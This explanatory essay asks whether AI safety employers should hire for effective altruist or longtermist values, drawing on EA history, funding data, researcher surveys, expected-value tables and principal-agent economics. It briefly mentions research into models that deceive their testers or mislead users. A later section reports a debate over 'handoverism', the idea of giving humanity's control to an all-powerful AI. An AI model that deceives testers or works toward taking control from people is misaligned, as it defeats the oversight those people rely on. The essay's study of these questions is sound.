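# Should AI safety researchers be hired for effective altruist values?

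## Effective altruism, AI safety and what "value-aligned" means

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers study how a model arrives at its answers, test whether it deceives people or would help someone build a weapon, and look for ways to train it to behave as its developers intend. Other people in the field work on security, policy or export controls for computer chips. Capabilities work, by contrast, makes AI systems more powerful. Many in the field worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

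Much of AI safety's early money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and to act on the answer. Employers in the field still disagree about whether new researchers should share EA's priorities. Those who prefer this often say they want "value-aligned" researchers, meaning people who share the values of a group or employer. (Aligning AI systems is a separate matter.) Employers use the term for at least five different things, and some of their disagreement is probably about which one they mean.

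### From malaria nets to AI

EA dates to 2009, when two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) describes the idea as treating charity and ethics like a maths problem. Someone who reasons this way asks how many people a cause would help, whether anybody else is already working on it, and whether the remedy works when tested. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) gives the movement's shorthand for a good cause, "important, neglected, and tractable", and lists what this reasoning has paid for, from malaria nets to getting lead out of paint. She writes that AI safety started with the same reasoning.

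The movement's standard is stricter than pursuing a chosen cause well. In *Effective Altruism*, a paper on how inclusive the movement can be, the philosopher Berg (2018) argues that EA means promoting the impartial good, counting everyone's interests regardless of the giver's attachments. One of her invented donors, Beatriz, cares about reproductive rights in the United States and gives to charities that are good at defending them. She promotes her own value effectively but falls outside EA, because the same money would do more good for much poorer women elsewhere. If Congress settled the matter, Beatriz might stop giving, whereas a donor who follows EA's standard would move on to the next most useful cause.

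Berg's point about donors also applies to researchers. Suppose someone has wanted to make AI safe since the age of fifteen and would never switch to working on malaria, even if the numbers favored it. By Berg's standard that person isn't an effective altruist, but it is hard to see what more a safety laboratory could ask of them.

Longtermism is the further view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and extinction would prevent all of those lives as well as ending ours. Longtermists therefore put great weight on even a small reduction in the chance of extinction, and AI is one area where that might be possible. But the argument for AI safety doesn't depend on longtermism. Anyone who thinks AI could kill a large number of people within the next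 few decades has reason enough to work on AI safety simply because they want those people to live.

### How the movement came to staff a field

In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, and by 2025 more than a thousand did. Those figures come from 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by a career-advice organisation that grew up inside EA. Its staff attribute part of the growth to the arrival of powerful language models and a good part to field-builders, the people and bodies that fund, train or recruit for a field instead of doing its research. (80,000 Hours is itself a field-builder, so it has an interest in that conclusion.)

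The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). One of its teams works to bring more people into preventing global catastrophes, now mostly those that AI might cause. Bergal, a member of that team, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that it gave over $150 million in 2025. The recipients include 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, university groups, and training programmes such as MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors.

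Bergal also reports the best evidence on what this spending did. In 2023 her team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers, without offering a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours, and 12 per cent named one of EA's own conferences. These figures are probably too high, for two reasons that Bergal gives. The team found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing, and people who answer a funder's questionnaire may have that funder's projects in mind. The figures also describe only the years 2020 to 2022. Even if the true figures are much lower, a large part of the field seems to have entered through a small number of programmes and organisations, many of them set up by effective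 altruists.

Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, came to AI safety through EA. He told Bergal that he found EA online at 14 and made friends in the Cambridge EA group as a student. He expected to go into finance, but a call with 80,000 Hours put him in touch with people who did safety research for a living. He then did a year of internships and took a job at Anthropic. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety students, got to know people there, and went on to MATS. Bergal doesn't mention EA in her summary of his account. She thinks entering the field through EA was much more common before 2023 and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly.

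AI did not take over the whole movement. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledges that AI safety gets the most emphasis now but says "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He says global health and development has received much more of the money for many years.

### Five things an employer might mean

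When most applicants came from one community, a hirer could use membership as a proxy for nearly everything else worth knowing about their motives. Doing so hides the following differences.

1. Identifying with EA. The person calls themselves an effective altruist, and perhaps goes to the conferences and gives away a tenth of their income.
2. Holding longtermist moral views. This is a position about what matters, and a person can reach it without ever meeting an effective altruist.
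3. Believing that AI could cause catastrophe. This is a forecast and not a value at all, though hirers often file it under values.
4. Being committed to the employer's mission. The person wants this particular organisation to succeed at what it is trying to do, and would give something up for that.
5. Being trustworthy in conduct. The person keeps confidences, reports results that embarrass them, and doesn't cut corners when nobody is looking.

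Ines, an invented candidate, has spent nine years protecting hospital networks from hackers. She expects that within fifteen years someone will use AI to bring down a country's power supply, or do something much worse, and she is ready to take a 40 per cent pay cut to help prevent it. She is a practising Catholic who thinks she owes more to her family and her parish than to strangers. She finds talk of trillions of future people idle, and she has never read anything by an effective altruist. At her last job she reported a flaw that her manager had asked her to keep quiet about.

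Ines doesn't identify with EA and isn't a longtermist, but she does believe in the danger, and her record suggests that an employer can trust her. Her commitment to the mission depends on the employer. She would gladly join a non-profit that tests AI models for governments. She would also do honest work on the safety team of a company that builds such models, even though she thinks the company shouldn't be building them. Whether she is "value-aligned" therefore depends on what the employer wants her to be aligned with.

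A person's standing in the EA movement can also be a poor guide to their conduct. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was once the face of EA, according to eNCA, and a court later convicted him of fraud.

Commitment means caring about reducing serious harm from AI and acting on that concern even when it requires sacrifice, whatever the moral reasons. Context means knowledge of the AI safety field, including its people, arguments and vocabulary. Ines has commitment but lacks context, which she could pick up in a few months of reading and conversation without changing her moral views. However, interviewers can detect context much more easily than commitment, and may credit a fluent candidate with both.

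Recruiters at EA organisations have noticed part of this problem. Anyone hiring for AI safety research presumably wants a person who is passionate about making AI safe, just as an animal charity wants someone who cares about animals. Whether that person must also be an effective altruist is a separate question. An applicant to the animal charity might be devoted to animals but find EA's habit of ranking causes pointless, and it isn't obvious that the charity should mind.

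### The charge that the word hides an orthodoxy

In *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, critics within the movement writing under the shared pseudonym ConcernedEAs (2023) gave a harsher account. They argued that when effective altruists call someone value-aligned, they usually mean that the person subscribes to a package of views that EA's core institutions share and promote, not just that the person wants to do the most good. The critics listed these views: EA itself and longtermism; utilitarianism, usually the "total" kind, which adds up well-being across everyone who will ever live; putting probabilities on beliefs and updating them; expert-led philanthropy in a liberal spirit; a view of history as progress; ranking causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness; and a "techno-utopian" approach to existential risk, which measures what humanity stands to lose by the value that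 vast numbers of advanced beings could one day create across the cosmos. They added that hardly any of this follows from wanting to do the most good.

The main reply, in the comments under the piece, offered a much less demanding definition. A person is value-aligned with EA if they would make some personal sacrifice to benefit others and believe that helping more is better than helping less. The commenter said that even a socialist who sabotages shipments of foreign aid would qualify, provided he sincerely thought it the best way to help and would change course if he learned otherwise. Another reader objected that the reply had added an idea to this definition by expecting the reformed saboteur to judge problems by their "tractability", a concept that fits revolutions badly.

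The thin definition is little use in hiring, because Ines meets it and so would most nurses. An employer who rejects applicants for lacking value-alignment must mean something more demanding. The commenter conceded that people often use the term the way ConcernedEAs describe, and objected only that this is a misuse. The critics give their impression of how insiders talk but don't count hiring decisions, so we don't know how often the full package decides who gets a job. Their simplest and most useful advice is that anyone who says "value-aligned" should say which values they mean.

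### What safety researchers believe

There seems to be no recent figure for how many safety researchers call themselves effective altruists, or how many are longtermists. Bergal's 60 per cent measures influence, and a student can join a university group for companionship without ever adopting EA's beliefs. The evidence on identity is mainly insiders' impressions, which agree with one another. Olvera writes that many people now join because they care about AI and its risks, not because of EA, and that AI safety is in practice becoming a separate movement. An essay on the EA Forum, *The soul of EA is in trouble*, describes former effective altruists who now identify solely as people working on AI safety, and calls the shift "more of a tidal wave" than a trend.

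The closest thing to a direct measurement is a survey from 2024, which is now old. The company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, and about 250 effective altruists outside that work. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on two web forums. Only about a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be effective altruism's primary focus, though the group had predicted that over 40 per cent would. The effective altruists also scored higher on compassion as a moral value, and the researchers scored higher on liberty. In the discussion under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a critic objected to another part of the questionnaire, which asked how "promising" each cause was, because people may call a small, undeveloped cause promising without ranking it first. The surveyors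 replied that they had concluded effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism mainly from two questions that asked about it directly. Because the respondents were volunteers from two forums, the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the results do make it unsafe to infer that an effective altruist is a longtermist.

Newer polls show moral disagreement among the researchers. *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* (2026) reports that a small panel and forum readers were split over whether their field neglects the suffering of animals and other non-humans. One panellist thought it extremely likely that non-human animals experience most suffering, and that only a tiny minority of safety researchers took AI's risks for them seriously. If the panellist is right, most of the field doesn't apply the impartial standard as widely as many effective altruists would.

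Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe may separate safety researchers from other AI researchers more sharply than any moral theory does. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers of all kinds for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry. The share who take the danger seriously must be larger, since a person can think a disaster possible and still worry more about something else. Even so, AI researchers as a whole are a very different population from the people who apply to safety laboratories.

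### The positions in the dispute

A values screen is any step in hiring at which an employer accepts or rejects people for what they care about or believe. The opposite is mission-neutral hiring, in which the employer judges only ability and conduct, not whether candidates share its purpose. Real procedures tend to fall between the two. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 round and made about 120 offers. It ranked candidates in empirical research with a formula that gave 50 per cent of the weight to research skills, 35 per cent to technical execution, 15 per cent to soft skills and none to moral views. But the first application form asked about motivation, and the mentors' rankings determined who got an offer.

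Some employers want researchers who share EA's or longtermism's priorities, because they expect such people to choose the right problems when no manager can check. Others ask only for commitment, whether it comes from utilitarianism, religion or having small children. Defenders of mission-neutral hiring answer that good researchers are scarce, and that a competent professional will do the work properly whatever they believe. ConcernedEAs want employers to deliberately hire people with unorthodox views, to guard against uniform thinking. Some recruiters vary the requirement by role, since an organisation can be indifferent to its accountant's moral philosophy and still care a good deal about the aims of whoever sets its research agenda.

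## Whether longtermist values change which research gets done

AI safety researchers set much of their own agenda. Nobody has a settled list of the experiments that would make advanced AI safe, so a new hire may spend months deciding whether to study how models deceive their testers or how to stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice. The manager who approves the choice often can't tell which will matter more.

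The best argument for hiring longtermists in particular starts from that freedom. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, patients complain, newspapers report it and the company has a commercial reason to fix it. Human extinction produces no complaints before it happens and would leave nobody to complain afterwards, so people will work on it only if they decide in advance that even a small chance of it matters a great deal. Longtermists seem more likely than most people to do so. (They might also work harder on things nobody can measure, but that is an argument about effort.) O'Donovan and colleagues found that few AI researchers worry most about existential risk.

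This argument works only if longtermists choose different research from other people who also think AI is dangerous. Whether they do depends on some numbers.

### Counting lives

Suppose a researcher can choose between two projects that cost the same. Project A will save 2,000 lives for certain. Project B will cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so B saves 8,200 present lives in expectation, meaning on average over many such gambles. That is about four times as many as A saves, even without counting future generations.

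B can be the better choice even for someone like Ines, the hospital security specialist, who puts her family before strangers. If the 2,000 people saved by A could be anyone on Earth, then A improves each relative's chance of survival by about one in four million, while B improves it by one in a million.

For a person who counts only the living, the two projects are equally good when B cuts the chance of extinction by 2,000 divided by 8.2 billion, or about 2.4 in ten million. That person picks B if the cut is larger and A if it is smaller, though a longtermist may still pick B when it is smaller. The table assumes that a trillion more people will live if humanity survives.

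| Cut in the chance of extinction | Present lives saved, on average | Choice, counting the living | Present and future lives saved, on average | Choice, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,200 | B | about 1,008,000 | B |
| 1 in 10 million | 820 | A | about 101,000 | B |
| 1 in 100 million | 82 | A | about 10,000 | B |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | A | about 1,000 | A |

So counting future people changes the choice only when B's effect lies between about 2 in a billion and 2.4 in ten million. The range narrows if the future is short. Suppose humanity faces a one-in-six chance of extinction every century. It would then last about five more centuries on average. At ten billion births a century, that makes 50 billion future people instead of a trillion, and the lower end rises to about 3 in a hundred million. A longtermist who expects a short future therefore has less reason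 to disagree with other people about the choice.

The example assumes that all lives count equally, that extinction would come soon enough to kill nearly everyone now alive, and that B does no harm, though a real safety project might raise the risk by helping to make AI more powerful. It also assumes that the researcher is risk-neutral, meaning that they value a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8.2 billion people exactly as much as saving 8,200 for certain. Many sensible people aren't risk-neutral, and because B will almost certainly achieve nothing, they could prefer to save 2,000 people for certain without having miscalculated.

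The researcher must also trust the estimate, and nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction. If the true effect is ten times smaller than estimated, someone who counts only the living should have chosen A. A longtermist who expects a trillion future people should still choose B even if it is 500 times smaller. This makes longtermists hard to talk out of working on a neglected problem, which their defenders like, but equally hard to talk out of working on a useless one.

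### AI safety without longtermism

Several writers close to EA have argued that the case for AI safety can be made without appealing to future people. In *“Long-termism” vs. “existential risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) complained that the movement was increasingly using the word "long-termism" to describe itself. He wrote that if advocates talk about existential risk instead, critics will argue about whether we are likely to die soon, which he thought was the question most worth settling. Talking about longtermism invites critics to ask how anyone can know what our actions will do to the year 30,000. The newsletter Future Matters summarised his claim as a worry that longtermism is a worse brand than existential risk, though not necessarily a worse philosophy.

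Neel Nanda (2022) made a stronger claim in *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”*. He argued that most of what effective altruists conclude about how to act is justified if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within his lifetime and at least a 0.1 per cent chance that biology does, for instance through an engineered pandemic. He called the usual discussion of future generations an unnecessary distraction. Nanda is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, cares significantly more about people alive now than about people in the distant future, and doesn't really identify as a longtermist. He thought these disagreements had "basically no important implications for my actions".

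Three years later, Nanda (2025) wrote in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* that he still identified as an effective altruist. An employer who screened for longtermism would have turned away a future senior researcher whom an employer screening for EA identity would have accepted. The journalist Matthew Yglesias took much the same view of longtermism in *What's long-term about “longtermism”?*, writing that curbing existential risk seems important without any big philosophical ideas.

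One reader of Nanda's post objected that he had shown that existential risk is important, but not that it is the best thing to work on. Nanda agreed that this was a fair criticism. It also applies to choosing research problems, because researchers have to rank them, and knowing that many are important doesn't help much with that.

Nanda's 1 per cent gives a rough idea of which row of the table describes a real researcher. Suppose that everyone in AI safety, a little over a thousand people, together removes a tenth of that risk. This cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, so each person's average share is about one in a million, as in Project B. The tenth is a guess, but someone who counts only the living would do better with Project A only if the field removed less than about a fortieth of the risk. Project A is also a demanding comparison, since very few careers save 2,000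 lives.

### Where the difference returns

On these numbers, longtermists and people who count only the living would both go into AI safety, but they won't always agree. If the field grew to ten thousand people and still cut a 1 per cent risk by only a tenth, each person's average share of the reduction would fall to one in ten million. Someone who counts only the living should then look for other work, while a longtermist should stay. Longtermism could therefore matter more in a crowded field than in a small one.

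But a different forecast can cancel this effect. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that many people she meets in San Francisco put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more. At 10 per cent, the figure for each of the ten thousand researchers returns to one in a million. People in the field disagree about the size of the risk by a factor of ten or more, so an employer trying to predict what a candidate will work on may learn more from the candidate's forecasts than from their ethics.

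The two groups also differ over distant dangers. A danger that arrives in 2150 threatens almost nobody alive today, so a person who counts only the living has little reason to work on it. Strong longtermism is the view that we may be obliged to do what is best for the long-term future and set nearer concerns aside. *A case against strong longtermism* describes several projects with distant pay-offs that people who hold this view might take on besides reducing the risk of extinction, such as saving money for later generations to spend, improving institutions, or trying to stop a bad set of values from becoming permanent.

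But many people who work on AI now expect the danger soon. According to Teslo, some circles in San Francisco think that AI systems able to improve themselves without limit could be only months away. If they are right, nearly everyone at risk is already alive, and a fund for later generations would have no time to pay out. Short forecasts therefore reduce the disagreement between longtermists and their colleagues about which research to do.

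Within a laboratory, the most important disagreement is probably about disasters that would kill nearly everyone. One team might work to prevent AI-assisted pandemics that could kill 99% of people, while another works to prevent AI systems from killing everyone. Counted in present lives, the disasters are almost equally bad, with 8.1 billion deaths against 8.2 billion, so a researcher who counts this way should join the team working on the more likely disaster. A longtermist also counts future people, and survivors of the pandemic might rebuild. If a trillion future people are at stake, extinction is more than a hundred times worse to a longtermist, who should choose the second team even if its disaster is fifty times less likely. Both researchers would pass a test of commitment, so the test would not distinguish them.

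There seems to be no study comparing what longtermists and other researchers at the same laboratory choose to work on. Nanda describes one case, his own, in which the moral disagreement changed almost nothing.

### New moral questions, and the pull of money

Supporters of EA also make an argument that doesn't depend on estimates of the future population. Advanced AI will raise moral questions that common sense does little to answer, such as whether an AI system can have rights, or whether it would be good for one country to win the race to build the most powerful systems. Researchers may have to answer quickly, with no institution to guide them. The industry also offers a lot of money, status and political influence, and people's ideas of what is useful tend to shift towards whatever brings these rewards. A community that discusses right and wrong openly, and honours members who make sacrifices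 to do the right thing, can counteract this. EA's supporters think it is the best available community of this kind, partly because its members are used to changing what they work on.

EA co-founder William MacAskill gives examples of the work this could lead to. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he argues that effective altruists should go well beyond traditional AI safety and help the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. The problems he thinks others neglect include the welfare of AI systems, the character that developers give them, their ability to persuade people, and the concentration of power among a few people. Other effective altruists have concluded that their ideas led them to the right problem and have now served their purpose. *The soul of EA is in trouble* calls it dangerous to take this view too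 far.

MacAskill's list is a useful test of which values matter. Researchers will take AI welfare seriously only if they are willing to give moral weight to beings that aren't human, which they can do without caring about the distant future. Concentration of power should worry anyone who values living in a democracy. To work on the problems in the list, researchers need moral curiosity and a wide circle of concern, which are both distinct from longtermism.

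The argument also isn't specific to EA. Ines's church reasons explicitly about right and wrong too, and it has praised people for giving up money for much longer than EA has. She might need persuading to consider the welfare of software, but so would many effective altruists.

Some critics doubt the field still needs so much improvisation. Research agendas have taken shape, particularly in areas such as the control of computer chips, and a competent person can follow one without reasoning from first principles. People also often behave well without moral theory. EA's supporters answer that ordinary decency works best in familiar situations, and a world transformed by AI would be unfamiliar. That seems right for the few people who decide what a laboratory should do next, but less so for someone who maintains its testing software.

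The claim that EA protects people from the pull of money is harder to defend. One critic on the EA Forum called the movement's AI safety work a talent programme for Anthropic. A researcher on the forum disagreed, estimating from experience that effective altruists made up less than a quarter of the trust and safety teams at leading AI companies but over 80 per cent of the scrappiest, least glamorous safety projects. Both were giving impressions, and both could be right, since a movement can supply people to both the companies and these projects. The fraud at FTX, committed by an effective altruist, is a worse problem for the argument. Nanda took it as a reminder not to do evil things for clever altruistic reasons.

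The claim that most of the best safety researchers hold EA-like values, whatever they call themselves, depends on who decides which research is best. Some of EA's supporters make this claim, and they naturally favour work on the problems they care about. Someone who thought the best safety research was about bias or job losses would list different researchers, with far fewer effective altruists among them.

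### Whether these values steer research the wrong way

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru agrees that EA's values change the research agenda, and thinks they do harm. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), she wrote that EA's ideology was driving AI research and had set off a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. Similar critics often add that attention to imagined future machines diverts money and talent from people AI is hurting now.

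Research on the safety of future AI systems has received large sums. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a position paper from a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, reports that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to alignment-focused safety research. OpenAI has offered grants for work on the safety of "superhuman" systems since 2023. Governments, companies and venture capitalists, as well as philanthropists, back the UK's Alignment Project.

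These figures don't show what the money would otherwise have paid for. Some of it might have gone to research on discrimination or surveillance, but a donor frightened of extinction could just as easily have given it to pandemic prevention. The figures also suggest that funders have a lot of influence over which research gets done. If a grant pays only for research on superhuman systems, a laboratory that depends on such grants will study superhuman systems whatever its staff believe, and changing how it hires would make little difference. Longtermism is a poor explanation for why the British project's backers support it, since a government can worry about catastrophe because it has citizens to protect.

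A related complaint is that longtermists define safety too narrowly. Much of what makes AI safe is ordinary engineering: making systems reliable, protecting them from tampering, and finding out why they fail. Many people do this work without thinking about extinction, and a laboratory that counted only research on existential problems as safety research could overlook this work and the people who do it.

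Defenders of longtermist research reply that much of it addresses both present and future harms. A method that detects when a model is misleading its user helps a patient with a medical question today and might help prevent something far worse later. Some projects do serve both purposes, but researchers have limited time and sometimes must choose. Work on present harms then resembles Project A, whose benefits are visible and fairly certain. Critics who think the chance of catastrophe is tiny are right to prefer that work, given their estimate, so much of this disagreement is about probability, though both sides usually treat it as one about values.

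A newer objection is that effective altruism has become too open to handing the future to AI. Williams (2026) argues this in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, and says humanists should take the lead instead. Critics call this openness "handoverism". In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Williams defines it as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide the direction of our species. Williams calls the belief mainstream within EA, while allowing that people outside EA hold it too, and cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. The estimate is rough, because Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay, and much of what she describes in it comes from conversations.

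A longtermist who adds up well-being without caring whose it is could count a trillion happy AI systems as the trillion future lives in the table, which need not be human. By that calculation, it would be worth losing everyone now alive to raise the chance of such a future by just under one percentage point. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a cosmos full of blissful AIs. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the danger extends to people who don't want AI to succeed us, because many of them hope that "posthumans", radically altered versions of ourselves, will replace our biological species.

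Several of the people suspected of supporting handover deny it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has rejected the idea that he or his company supports it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds this consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. He also reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike has disavowed handover and that another, Boaz Barak, wants humans to keep control. Williams remains unconvinced, partly because other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

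Some of those who do accept handover don't seem to want it. The AI developer whose remarks open Teslo's essay told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence existed. Mowshowitz has looked for alternatives, and the only better one he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. People in this position have a bleak forecast, and hiring humanists wouldn't improve it, though humanists might try harder to find an alternative.

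Alexander defends a version of handover. Teslo quotes him as saying that he would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided that people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. She doubts that anyone could ever establish that. Longtermists have more reason than most to share her doubt, because a mistaken handover could be permanent and would spoil the whole future they want to protect. Two longtermists can therefore disagree about handover, which may be the largest decision in the field, and an employer who wants to know a candidate's position will have to ask about it directly.

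## Why motivation matters when results are hard to measure

A candidate can give good answers about which dangers matter most and still do poor work on them when nobody is checking. Most employers guard against this by tracking results. A sales manager, for example, can identify a poor salesperson from sales figures without asking about their values.

Safety work seldom produces results that an employer can easily count, because success is often an accident that did not happen. Suppose a researcher builds a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident at an AI company from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The company's chance of going ten years without an accident rises from about 82 per cent to about 90 per cent. An employer who was initially 50 per cent sure that the safeguard worked would be only about 53 per cent sure after ten years without an accident, and by then the researcher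 would probably have left.

Because safety is hard to measure, employers count other things, such as papers, benchmark scores and flaws found before a release. These all relate to safety, but a researcher can do well on them without making anything safer. When a model passes a safety test, the model may be safe or the test may be weak, and the person most likely to know which is the one who wrote the test. Some people in the field think this is a reason to keep safety organisations small. They argue that nobody is sure what counts as progress, and that some apparent progress also makes AI more powerful, so each added layer of management gives people another reason to make their work look good.

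### How a trading firm hired

In May 2022 somebody asked Caroline Ellison how important it was for effective altruist organisations to hire people who shared their aims as they grew. She posted her answer online, and EA Forum's *Hiring*, an index of posts about recruitment, lists it under her name. She described hiring at one organisation, presumably Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. According to *Caroline Ellison* (Rubin, 2023), she was about to become Alameda's co-chief executive in July 2021 and was a major player in Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto empire.

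She argued that shared values matter more when an organisation's goal is less "legible", meaning harder for an outsider to judge from results. A firm that wants to make money can see roughly how much each person brings in and pay them accordingly. An organisation that researches how to make the long-run future go well has no such figure, so it depends more on people who already share its goal. She also thought that the more decisions someone makes on the organisation's behalf, the more their own aims matter.

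In practice, Ellison mostly hired the most competent person available and gave some weight to whether they were an effective altruist, "but not a ton". She thought hiring only effective altruists would have been "fatally limiting" to the firm's growth. She was strict when choosing who would manage many people or make large decisions, but even then she thought she learned more from working with someone over time than from whether they identified with EA. She warned that her firm's goals were fairly legible, and that she would expect hiring effective altruists to matter more where goals weren't legible.

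She also accepted substitutes for EA. One was strong personal loyalty to the organisation or the people in it. Another was a share in the firm, for someone who values their tenth million about as much as their first. These may suit a trading firm, but they transfer badly to AI safety. Shares in an AI company gain value when the company does well, which it could do by avoiding a disaster or, just as easily, by releasing a model before a competitor does.

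Bankman-Fried commented on a draft, and Ellison credited him with significantly influencing her thinking. Six months later, she was no longer Alameda's chief executive. In *Who Is Alameda Research's Caroline Ellison?* (2022), CoinDesk wrote that she had reportedly told staff the firm may have misused money belonging to clients of FTX, Bankman-Fried's exchange. CoinDesk also asked whether she had had the power to say no.

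Her point about legible goals is sound regardless of who makes it, and the collapse doesn't refute it. But the collapse exposes a gap in her advice. An employer could follow all of it and never find out whether a candidate would refuse an improper order. Loyalty to the people in charge makes refusal less likely, and her advice puts the most loyal people in the positions where refusing would matter most.

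One reader suggested that Ellison was working around the real problem, unclear goals. A research organisation could divide its large aim into smaller ones, each with a target, such as publishing a certain number of policy briefs or doubling the downloads from its website. Applicants could then see what they were joining, and people who disagreed could leave. That would probably help with recruitment. But staff would also learn from the targets what they had to do to look successful, and a policy brief that nobody needed would count as much as a good one.

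### When pay pulls effort away

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs that contain several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters said teachers would work harder, while opponents said they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill whatever was in the test. Both sides could be right, because a bonus affects both how hard people work and what they work on.

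Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the case for rewarding one task gets weaker when the other tasks competing for the worker's time are harder to measure. If one of those hard-to-measure tasks is essential, the best contract can be a flat salary, even when the employer can measure everything else well. They used this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing a remodel on time, even though delays are common and frustrating. With a bonus, the builder would finish on time by taking less care. Commercial buyers do offer such bonuses, because commercial construction is more standardised and they can specify and check the quality.

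A small model shows how this could work in a safety laboratory. A researcher has two tasks. She can run standard tests on new models, which her employer counts, or she can look for dangers that the tests would miss, which it can't count. She puts effort *x* into the tests and earns *w* for each unit. She puts effort *s* into the search, and each unit is worth *m* to her because she cares about the outcome. The cost to her of all this effort is (*x* + *s*)²/2, so she chooses *x* and *s* to make the following as large as possible:

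*wx* + *ms* − (*x* + *s*)²/2

The more total effort a researcher has put in, the more tiring another unit becomes, and it is equally tiring on either task. She therefore puts all her effort into the task with the higher return, and stops when the burden of another unit equals that return.

| Pay per unit of testing (*w*) | How much she cares about the search (*m*) | Effort on testing | Effort on the search |
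|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

When testing pays 1 and the researcher values the search at 0.3, she spends all her time on tests, even though she cares about what they miss. If the employer keeps the rate at 1 and hires someone who cares twice as much, the new researcher also spends all her time on tests, so the employer gains nothing from screening for values. If it cuts the rate to 0.2 instead, the original researcher moves all her effort to the search. Pay design can therefore achieve part of what a screen is meant to achieve, and a screen may fail if the pay is wrong.

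But changing pay isn't enough. At the lower rate, the researcher's total effort falls from 1 to 0.3, and only someone who cared more would search harder. A researcher who doesn't care at all never searches, so the pay cut only makes her run fewer tests. Commitment is therefore most valuable to employers who don't reward measured work heavily.

*w* could also stand for rewards other than salary, such as promotion, status and the praise that follows a successful product launch, which would have the same effect. An employer doesn't control all of these. A young researcher at a non-profit may earn a flat salary and still feel that every paper she publishes improves her chances of a job at a richer laboratory. Her employer could weaken this incentive to publish only by persuading other employers to value something else, or by hiring people who don't much want to leave.

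The model exaggerates how sharply people switch, because it treats the two tasks as perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general rule. Suppose a unit of testing is worth 1 to the employer and a unit of searching 3, and the employer can measure testing accurately. If each extra unit of testing displaces 0.2 units of searching, the best rate of pay for testing is 1 minus 3 × 0.2, or 0.4. If it displaces a third of a unit, the best rate is zero. But if testing gives the researcher ideas, so that each extra unit leads to 0.2 *more* units of searching, the best rate rises to 1.6. Some researchers may well notice things by running many experiments. An employer considering bonuses should find out whether its staff work this way before it follows the advice about teachers.

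### Managing without shared values

The same theory also supports mission-neutral hiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and need extra pay only to go beyond it. Someone on a flat salary will do a reasonable amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided among tasks, so the manager can ask for the right mix. A competent professional who has never worried about AI could do good safety work under this arrangement.

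When a researcher is looking for a kind of danger that nobody has described yet, a manager often can't know what to ask for, so the researcher has to choose what to work on. A flat salary removes one reason to choose badly, but the researcher still needs a reason to choose well.

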